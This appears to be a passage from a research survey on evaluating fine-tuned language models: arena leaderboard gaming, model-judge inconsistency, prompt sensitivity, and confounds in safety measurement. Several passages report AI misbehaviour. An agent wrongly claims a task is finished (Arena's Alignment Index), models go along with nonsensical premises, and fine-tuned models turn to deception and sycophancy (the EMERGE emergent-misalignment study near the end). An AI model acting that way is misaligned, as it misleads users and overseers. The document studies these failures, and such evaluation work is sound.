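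Arena's estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings will on average be 2.2 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high. But the versions developers test differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best would gain nearly 40 points over the average version, and that gain would remain after new votes were collected.

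Arena considers that second gain good because a benchmark should help people find the best model, but that depends on why voters liked the winning version. Meta's Llama 4 entry is a difficult case. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had actually released.

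### Training on the arena's prompts

A developer can also train a model on what arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its battles and that the study had left many of them out. Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

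Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. In the prompts that Cohere had received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To find out how much such data might be worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of arena data and the same amount of training. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, where a model judge compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

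| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled and the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill.

The win rates alone can't establish that. MMLU barely measures how well a model writes, so a model that had really improved at answering people's questions could produce the same table. A different set of open-ended prompts, from people who don't use the arena, would have been a better check. The experiment does show that an open-ended score can rise steeply with no gain on a closed test, just as training on closed questions can raise a multiple-choice score without improving written answers.

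Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the experiment is not evidence about the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's. But that correlation comes from models that hadn't been trained to do well on the arena, and training on arena data might raise a model's scores from the judge more than its scores from human voters. The size of the gain on the real site is unknown.

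### The current rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to let each developer test only a few versions at once, for instance three. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Developers may test several private versions, "subject to our system's constraints", and may withdraw them. Arena still gives them conversation data from these tests, so developers who test more versions get more data.

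Arena has tightened some of its rules. The site, then called LMArena, at first planned to mark a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since September 2025, it has labeled any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

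Arena also changed which models it accepts, which matters more to anyone checking a fine-tuned model. Under the April 30 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it accepted any publicly available model. It now accepts only "first-party foundation models", which seems to exclude a company's fine-tuned version of somebody else's model. Such a company would have to run its own comparison or pay for one.

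Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June. Arena's customers include the laboratories it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Arena favours anyone, and the code that computes the ratings is public.

Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out longer tasks by signals such as how often users have to correct them. Until the end of September, the correction score rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user complained, so a model that made no mistakes earned nothing. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures that a voter could easily miss, such as an agent wrongly reporting that it has finished.

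### A model in place of the voters

Collecting thousands of human votes is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model to compare the answers instead. In Chiang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the human voters did. Model judges can be biased towards longer answers, familiar formatting and whichever answer comes first (or second). To counter this position bias, Arena-Hard shows the judge each pair in both orders.

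Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how consistent such a judge is. She kept the 500 prompts and the answers of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, the same and varied only the judge's instructions. The judge, GPT-4.1, was set to always choose its most probable token, which in theory should produce the same output for the same input. In October 2026, she ran each of eight sets of instructions at least twice and scored the results on a scale where 50 means the two models are level.

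Three identical runs with the standard instructions gave similar scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of prompts had a different result (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. Most of these moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% switched from one winner to the other. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out, much as answer flips do in a multiple-choice score.

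New instructions added to this instability:

| Change from the standard instructions | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge told that the task is coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy comes first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

In the second row, telling the judge to put accuracy above helpfulness barely affected the score but changed the verdict on a noticeable number of prompts. Yorke had no correct verdicts to compare with, so the new verdicts may be better or worse.

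In an earlier run, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Only 131 of 496 prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs with GPT-4.1.

Yorke deliberately chose two models that were almost evenly matched, which makes close calls common, and she warns that the rates would probably differ for a less even pair. But a parent model and a mildly damaged fine-tuned version are also likely to be almost evenly matched. Her results suggest that the total from a model judge is usable for comparing them if the instructions stay the same. They also suggest that a list of the prompts on which the new model "lost" is unreliable unless several runs agree.

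Rerunning the judge on the same comparisons doesn't make the test any larger. Even with no ties, 500 verdicts would reliably detect only a preference of about 56–44 or stronger. More prompts would help, and they are cheap with a model judge, but they would not help with errors the judge can't recognise. Chandak and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, so a model judge may share human voters' tendency to favour confident mistakes.

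### Do closed and open rankings agree?

If multiple-choice tests ranked models the same way voters do, developers would not need to collect votes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test this on Chinese models in *SuperCLUE*. They wrote 300 open-ended questions and turned each into a four-option question with the same wording. GPT-4 judged the models' open-ended answers against ChatGPT's.

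Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on the closed questions. The same seven won or tied between 28.9% and 65.3% of the time on the open questions. With 300 questions, the differences among the closed scores are within sampling error, so the closed test barely distinguished these models.

Xu and colleagues also ran their own arena, which collected 9,900 votes. Scores on the closed questions correlated at 0.80 with the voters' preferences, compared with 0.87 for the open questions and 0.90 for open follow-up questions. A roughly equal mixture of closed and follow-up questions had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two formats complement each other. The idea is sensible, but there is very little evidence for it here, because the correlations come from only five models and the researchers picked the mixture that best fitted those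 models' results.

A much larger study suggests that closed tests contain more information about preferences than their averages show. In Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, the question is whether some benchmark questions predict preferences better than others. They call their method BenchAlign. It gives each question $m$ a weight $w_m$, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its results $x_{i,m}$:

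$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

The weights turn benchmark results into scores that work like arena ratings. Training adjusts the weights until these scores predict which of two models people would prefer, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model.

Gutierrez and colleagues had results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with more than 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many pairs of these large models each method put in the right order, where guessing would get half. The names in brackets are those of the systems that supplied the preferences:

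| Preference | Plain average of all questions | Best single task | Weighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

The plain average, which most developers look at, did little better than chance. The weighted average of the same answers did much better in all four cases, and it beat the best single task in three of them.

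The preferences in this study came from reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, rather than from human votes. The reward models scored each model's answers to the IFEval prompts. They may favor long, polished answers, as other judges do, so the weights could partly be predicting style. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, though as few as 20 models were enough when the researchers chose them with hindsight.

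Gutierrez and colleagues did not test the weights on fine-tuned models paired with their parents. Such pairs are usually much closer in quality than two models picked from thousands, so the weights would probably rank fewer of them correctly. Fine-tuning can also change a model's writing without changing its answers to closed questions, and no choice of weights could detect that.

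## Can an arena tell a model's error from a badly written prompt?

An arena vote records which of two answers someone preferred, but not what was wrong with the other one. Suppose someone looking at a cold glass types "why is it wet", and a fine-tuned model explains why the sea is wet. The model may have lost some of its understanding, or the prompt may be so vague that almost any model would have got it wrong. The problem could also be a mismatch between the prompt and the model, if the fine-tuned model would have correctly answered a full question about drops on a cold glass and its parent could have answered even the short version.

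### Ability, difficulty and fit

A simple equation keeps these causes apart. Let the quality of model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ be

$$q_{mp} = a_m - d_p + f_{mp} + e$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general ability, $d_p$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $e$ is the luck of a single attempt. $f_{mp}$ is the fit between the model and the prompt, which statisticians call an interaction. It is positive when the model does better on this prompt than we would expect from its ability and the prompt's difficulty.

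When a parent model (P) and its fine-tuned version (F) answer the same prompt, the difference in quality, leaving luck aside, is

$$q_{Pp} - q_{Fp} = (a_P - a_F) + (f_{Pp} - f_{Fp})$$

An advantage of arenas is that both models get the same prompt, so its overall difficulty can't explain why one of them lost. But one model may handle that particular prompt better than the other. If the parent model beats the fine-tuned one, it may be better in general or only better with that prompt, and the vote is the same in both cases. Over thousands of votes, these prompt-specific differences partly average out, which helps rank the models but hides where the fine-tuned one has got worse.

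Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the size of such terms for several models on MMLU, using four wordings of the prompt. Differences in difficulty between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The interaction between question and model, which reflects how the relative difficulty of questions varied from model to model, accounted for 10.5%. The models' overall level accounted for 6.7%, and everything involving the wording for only 2.7%.

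How well a model suits the prompt seems to matter a great deal in an arena. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million arena votes to predict how each of 130 models would rate on a given prompt. Its gain over the ordinary leaderboard in predicting votes was several times the leaderboard's gain over a coin toss. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, came out well ahead of an older GPT-4o on arithmetic but well behind it on suspenseful horror stories.

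Frick and colleagues suggest using these ratings to test whether a new model would be worse for a particular business. The business would sort its own prompts by topic and check the predicted win rates. A developer needs a similar test after fine-tuning, but the predictions depend on arena votes for the model being tested, and a privately fine-tuned model has none. The developer also couldn't tell from the predictions whether the model had lost its ability on a topic or was misreading the wording of the prompts.

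### Asking the same thing three ways

A developer can separate these by varying the prompt on purpose. Take an invented test with 100 questions, each in three versions. One is clear and in the developer's usual wording. Another is just as clear but reworded, such as "What makes the outside of a chilled glass go damp?" The last is vague, like "why is it wet". A grader who knows what each prompt is meant to ask marks every answer as acceptable or not. The table shows the number of acceptable answers from the parent and from three different fine-tuned versions:

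| Model | Clear | Reworded | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90 | 88 | 40 |
| Version 1 | 72 | 70 | 22 |
| Version 2 | 89 | 70 | 22 |
| Version 3 | 90 | 87 | 41 |

Version 1 gets 18 fewer answers right than the parent in every column, which points to a general loss. Version 2 is almost as good as the parent in the usual wording but much worse in any other, so it has become more sensitive to wording. Version 3 is fine, since it fails on 59 of the vague prompts and the parent fails on 60. A developer who read only Version 3's bad answers might well blame the fine-tuning for them.

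Versions 1 and 2 have the same scores on reworded and vague prompts. If an arena's visitors happened to write only prompts like those, the parent would beat both versions by about the same margin, and nothing in the votes would distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that needs a familiar phrasing. The clear prompts make the difference visible. To measure it, the developer can compare how much each model loses when the wording changes:

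$$(F_{\text{reworded}} - F_{\text{clear}}) - (P_{\text{reworded}} - P_{\text{clear}})$$

This is 0 for Version 1 and −17 for Version 2. It is noisy because it combines four scores. If rewording changes the verdict on 27 of Version 2's answers and 8 of the parent's, the margin of error is about ±11 points, so 100 questions are enough to detect a difference of 17 points but not one of 5.

A uniform loss of ability lowers scores most where a model was succeeding about half the time, and least near the top or bottom of the scale. A fine-tuned model may therefore seem especially sensitive to vague prompts only because its parent started with a lower score on them. Comparing clear prompts with reworded ones is safer because the parent scores about the same on both.

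Rewording a question also helps to show which topic a loss affects. If the fine-tuned model fails a question about Chaucer in every wording and the parent model doesn't, the loss probably concerns Chaucer rather than the phrasing.

### What a vote of "both are bad" adds

Arena lets visitors reject both answers, which seems to be what a developer would want for spotting bad prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe this vote with a simple rule. The voter has a threshold $r$, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable, and rejects both answers if

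$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Otherwise the voter picks the better one. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 10, that the parent's answer is worth 6 and the fine-tuned model's is worth 4:

| Situation | Parent | Fine-tuned | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 6 | 4 | 5 | Parent |
| Harder prompt | 4 | 2 | 5 | Both are bad |
| Stricter voter | 6 | 4 | 7 | Both are bad |

Prompt difficulty cancels out of an ordinary vote, but it affects whether voters reject both answers. Those rejections are useful because if voters reject both answers from many pairs of models, models in general probably can't answer the prompt well. But the prompt may be clear and the problem hard, so the developer still has to rewrite it and see whether the answers improve. The vote also doesn't record that the parent's answer is still two points better in both of the lower rows.

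An ordinary tie isn't good evidence that two models are equal either. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score the prompts from 3,000 arena battles for difficulty and objectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference. Many ties between a parent model and its fine-tuned version may therefore only mean that people asked easy questions.

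### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues used their rule to study whether voters' standards change. They took 1,260,967 votes from Arena's public log, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the weights were public or the developer had published a dated, fixed version. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. Voters had judged 14 pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

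From January to August 2024, rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, but the ranking did not shift with them. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00. (That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.) The extra rejections came almost entirely from votes that would otherwise have had a winner, so a developer would need more votes to detect the same preference.

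Chen and colleagues conclude, on good evidence, that people became pickier as they got used to better models. The rejection rate rose 1.90 points a month even when they compared only votes by the same person, identified by network address. People who started voting later were also stricter from the start. Their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection for each month later that they arrived.

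The main alternative explanation is that people began to ask harder questions. This is difficult to rule out because the log contains no prompts, but adjusting for its labels for language, subject and difficulty hardly changed the result. On easy English prompts, rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month. Comparing identical prompts over time would be the most direct check. The log's closest equivalent is a set of frequently repeated prompts, on which rejections rose by 1.61 points, but the margin of error was nearly two points, too large to tell whether there was a real increase.

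For a developer, it hardly matters whether the voters or their prompts changed. Suppose voters compare the parent model with a third model in January and reject both answers 17% of the time. In July, voters compare the fine-tuned version with the same third model and reject both answers 27% of the time. Six months of drift at the average rate would produce that ten-point rise even if fine-tuning had done no damage. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes, and judging by rejection rates, 17 of them would have seemed to be getting worse.

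The simplest solution is to test both models in the same weeks with the same voters. If that isn't possible, the developer can keep an unchanged pair of models in the arena and subtract its drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for the 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

This also affects an idea of Frick and colleagues for getting absolute ratings out of an arena. They add an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed rating of zero, which makes the chance of a double rejection

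$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}$$

where $\varphi$ is the exponential of a model's rating on that prompt. If both models have a $\varphi$ of 2, voters reject both answers 20% of the time, and if both have 5, about 9%. The formula is a sensible way to use votes that a normal rating wastes, but it assumes that "bad" always means the same thing. If voters get stricter, the ratings of unchanged models will fall.

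Changes in the rejection rate across the whole site reflect better models, stricter voters and different prompts. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) reports that the rate among the 25 best models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in 2026. The best models have evidently improved faster than voters' demands have grown. But the set of models and the prompts both kept changing, so we can't use the figure to estimate how any one model would do today.

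### One template for every question

Arena visitors word every prompt differently, so the effects of odd wordings tend to average out. But a closed benchmark usually puts all its questions into one template, a fixed text that introduces the question, labels the options and asks for the answer. A model that handles the template badly is at a disadvantage on every question. In Messing's formula for the error of a score, the part due to differences between questions shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the part due to the template shrinks only as the number of templates grows. His four wordings of MMLU gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, a range twice as wide as the margin of error for a before-and-after comparison on the full test.

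Comparing a parent with its fine-tuned version on the same template controls for whatever makes the template hard for both models, but not for how well the wording suits each one. In the invented test, Version 2 would pass a closed check if the template happened to use the wording it handles best, and would otherwise seem to have lost a fifth of its ability.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are as sensitive to templates as earlier work had claimed. They tested seven models, four of them open, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They first scored the answers in the traditional way, which for multiple choice meant comparing the probabilities of the options. Then they had the models write their answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged these against the correct ones.

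To see whether the template changes which model looks best, they ranked the models under each template and averaged the correlation between all pairs of rankings. An average of 1 means that every template gives the same order. With four models, two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbours have a correlation of 0.8.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Traditional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
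| ARC, challenge set | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC, Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, depending on the template. When the judge graded its written answers instead, its scores averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The model could evidently answer the questions whichever template was used, but probability scoring failed to detect this under some templates.

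Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores on ARC, though the multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and whether the models write an answer. The comparisons on NarrativeQA and MATH are cleaner because the models wrote their answers under both methods. On NarrativeQA, replacing a count of matching words with a judge made the rankings much more consistent. On MATH, the judge made no difference because the original program already recognised equivalent formulas, so a careful scoring program can work as well as a judge.

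The conclusion is less convincing for single questions. People checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On ARC, the verdict was the same for every template on 86% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, that was true of only 52%, so for about half of the questions, the choice of template affected whether Gemma-2 answered correctly. The average can stay steady despite these changes, as it does with answer flips after fine-tuning. A developer who looks at one question under one template can't tell whether the model answered wrongly because it lost a fact or because of how the prompt was worded.

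The choice of judge seems to matter little when the judge has the right answer in front of it. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Messing had three model judges decide, without an answer key, whether 141 answers were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of their instructions, by itself, accounted for less than 0.5%.

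### Does this hold for a damaged model?

That study tested seven models, but it did not compare a damaged fine-tuned model with its parent. A model trained on thousands of examples in one format could easily depend more on wording than a general chatbot does.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this most directly. He fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tried ten other wordings of that instruction. Sensitivity here is the standard deviation of the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, across the ten wordings:

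| Model | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

The two smaller models became much less sensitive. The largest model's change was not statistically significant under either training instruction, but the difference between the two changes was significant, so the choice of instruction can matter. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

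This is reassuring only about the task the models had trained on. Practice at judging search results should make a model's judgments vary less with the wording of the prompt, but it could still make the model worse at understanding other requests, which Choi did not test. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. After fine-tuning on a single template, all 12 of its models varied less across rewordings of the task they had practised. *PAFT* (2025) is less encouraging even about the trained task. It reports that the accuracy of an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 3 still varied considerably with the prompt, and that training on varied prompts reduced this variation.

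Choi's results also give some reason to doubt that a better scoring method makes sensitivity disappear. On a product-search task, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B seemed to increase its sensitivity when it wrote its answer (from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017), but not when he compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers (from 0.014 to 0.012 or 0.014). The written answers were in the right form more than 99% of the time, so format loss can't explain the increase. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

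The best evidence that general fine-tuning can increase sensitivity comes from an older comparison. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured how much the probability of a model's reply changes when another wording of the same request replaces the original. They included four raw pretrained models and their chat or instruction-tuned versions. These are the results for paraphrased prompts, where a higher number means more sensitivity:

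| Parent | MMLU, parent | MMLU, fine-tuned | Open-ended, parent | Open-ended, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

All four fine-tuned models were more sensitive than their parents on open-ended requests, but three of the four had hardly changed on MMLU. After chat training, Llama-2-7b was slightly less sensitive to paraphrasing on multiple-choice questions, but its sensitivity on open-ended requests had more than doubled, which a multiple-choice test alone would have missed. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index and also found that instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive than their parents.

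The index measures probabilities, not whether the answers are right, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean damage. A chat model that gives the same correct explanation in different words will look sensitive. Hua and colleagues' method, which has a judge read the answers, would show how much of the increase matters to a user, but nobody seems to have applied it to a damaged model and its parent.

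### Prompts with something missing

Many real prompts have no right answer because they leave out something the answer depends on. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five evaluation sets, most of them from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the prompts as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?"

Adding the missing context to prompts, such as the asker's level of expertise, made judges agree with each other more often (by 3 to 10 percentage points) and refer to style less often. In some cases it also changed which model of a pair won. The judges were people and models who had not written the prompts. Arena visitors know what they meant by their own prompts, so these results apply better to a private comparison with hired graders or a model judge. In that kind of comparison, the developer should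 write down the intended meaning of each prompt before anyone sees the answers.

An incomplete prompt doesn't excuse every bad answer, because a good model can ask for what is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this with agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. They took tasks that the agents could do, removed one or two details from the instructions, and let the agents put questions to a simulated user who knew the missing details. The figures are for 100 such tasks and count a success if at least one of three attempts worked:

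| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the pattern is still useful. The drop in the third column comes mostly from the prompt, since it is about the same for every model, while the recovery in the fourth depends on the model. The models differed more on a set of programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and went from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

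Each question an agent asks interrupts someone, so asking more isn't always better. Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where it asked any. They also found that vague wording could be worse than missing information. If the instructions mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often picked one and continued confidently. They were more likely to notice the problem when the instructions left the detail out entirely.

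Fine-tuning could plausibly damage this ability. A developer's training examples usually pair complete requests with complete answers, so none of them shows a case where the right reply is a question. The nutrition models that treated a greeting as food were clearly no longer checking whether the input described a meal. Pu and colleagues did not compare fine-tuned models with the original models, but their method would suit that comparison well.

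### Prompts that rest on a mistake

A prompt can also be complete but rest on a false premise. Asked "Why does water seep through a cold glass?", a good model will reply that the water comes from the air. Gostev's BullshitBench tests models on about 155 nonsensical questions. One asks how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. A model judges whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or goes along with it.

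Anthropic's models did best, and one of their replies read, "You can't meaningfully measure this." A Gemini model's reply began with an objection, then explained why indentation might be a good sign of engineering culture after all. Gostev describes the GPT and Gemini models he tested as roughly fifty-fifty. Giving a model more time to reason sometimes made its results worse. He found passages in GPT-5.4's reasoning where a brief doubt about the question was followed by many paragraphs of trying to solve it. His guess, a reasonable one, is that training rewards models heavily for solving tasks and seldom for recognising that a task makes no sense.

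A multiple-choice test can't reveal that a model has stopped questioning its instructions unless one of the options is an objection. Without that option, the model only has to pick the right answer from the list, so it loses no points for failing to object and would get no credit for objecting. An arena can reveal this loss, but only if the voter notices the mistake in the prompt.

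## Which tests together would reveal a loss?

If nobody notices that fine-tuning has damaged a model's written answers, other tests that rely on those answers can also give misleading results. For example, safety testers usually send the model harmful requests and have a second model judge its replies.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA settings and trained for five passes through the data. After each pass, they sent the model 1,840 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising unsafe content, to classify the replies.

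One of the datasets was ARC, where the correct reply to each question is a single letter. Models trained on it often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

| Model and training data | Accuracy on the trained task, before | After | Replies judged harmful, before | After |
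|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Science10k | 29.5% | 75.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7% | 77.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

Science10k also consists of science questions, but its answers explain the reasoning and average about 340 tokens, compared with one for ARC. The damage from training on ARC therefore probably came from the one-letter answers and not from the subject, though the datasets also differ in size and difficulty. Training on ARC probably made the model worse at replying in sentences, but a developer who saw only the first row would think it had made the model nine points better at science and nearly twice as dangerous.

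The same mistake can make a remedy look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the new weights to preserve earlier safety training, cut the harm rate in the first row from 48.7% to 4.5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that it also made replies more coherent, so some of that drop may have occurred because the replies became more coherent rather than safer.

The choice of test mattered even where incoherence was unlikely to be the problem. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B became less harmful on one set of requests and more harmful on another. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on general instructions, gave fewer harmful replies after the fifth training pass than after the first, but complied with more requests. Both trends can be real because a model can comply without doing harm. A study that judged only harm or only compliance would have reported just one of them.

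Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical replies with different judges and cut-offs. The share that counted as misaligned (broadly, harmful or contrary to what the developers intended) ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that a single judge's verdicts differed substantially across 12 wordings of its instructions. Using the same judge for the parent and the fine-tuned model removes much of this uncertainty, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, which it won't if only one of the models replies with single letters.

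Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is how hard the text is for another language model to predict. This takes little compute, and replies with high perplexity did tend to get more "unsafe" verdicts. But perplexity can miss damage such as repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so usually has low perplexity. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes replies with a median length of about 58,000 characters, and most of these replies repeated some passage at least three times.

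### Training a harmless control

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that has only become worse at answering can look similar, and Gupta and colleagues complain that few studies check for this carefully.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, EMERGE, to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two model judges scored each reply for behaviour and, separately, for coherence.

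For each bad dataset they also trained a control on good answers, using the same prompts in twelve of the thirteen cases. The training settings were the same too, so any damage that comes from fine-tuning as such should appear in both models. If $r$ is the share of coherent replies that show a behaviour, EMERGE measures the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

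A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible rise. The average was 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, which is strong evidence that the content of the answers caused the change. The one control with a large shift, 0.275, was a Ministral model trained on secure code. That was the only control dataset whose prompts differed from those in the matching bad dataset, so a control should share the prompts if possible.

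EMERGE also tests ability with ARC, GSM8K and IFEval. If the average falls by more than five points while misalignment rises, it marks the result as doubtful. These are some of the averages over all thirteen datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points:

| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
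| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Qwen3-8B would pass a check that includes multiple choice, mathematics and instruction following, yet the share of its replies that the judges found coherent fell by 26.5 points. The judges may have been too harsh on some replies. In one part of the benchmark, a judge marked reasonable short answers as incoherent until Domingues and colleagues showed it the earlier conversation. Even so, a fall this large is a good reason to read the replies.

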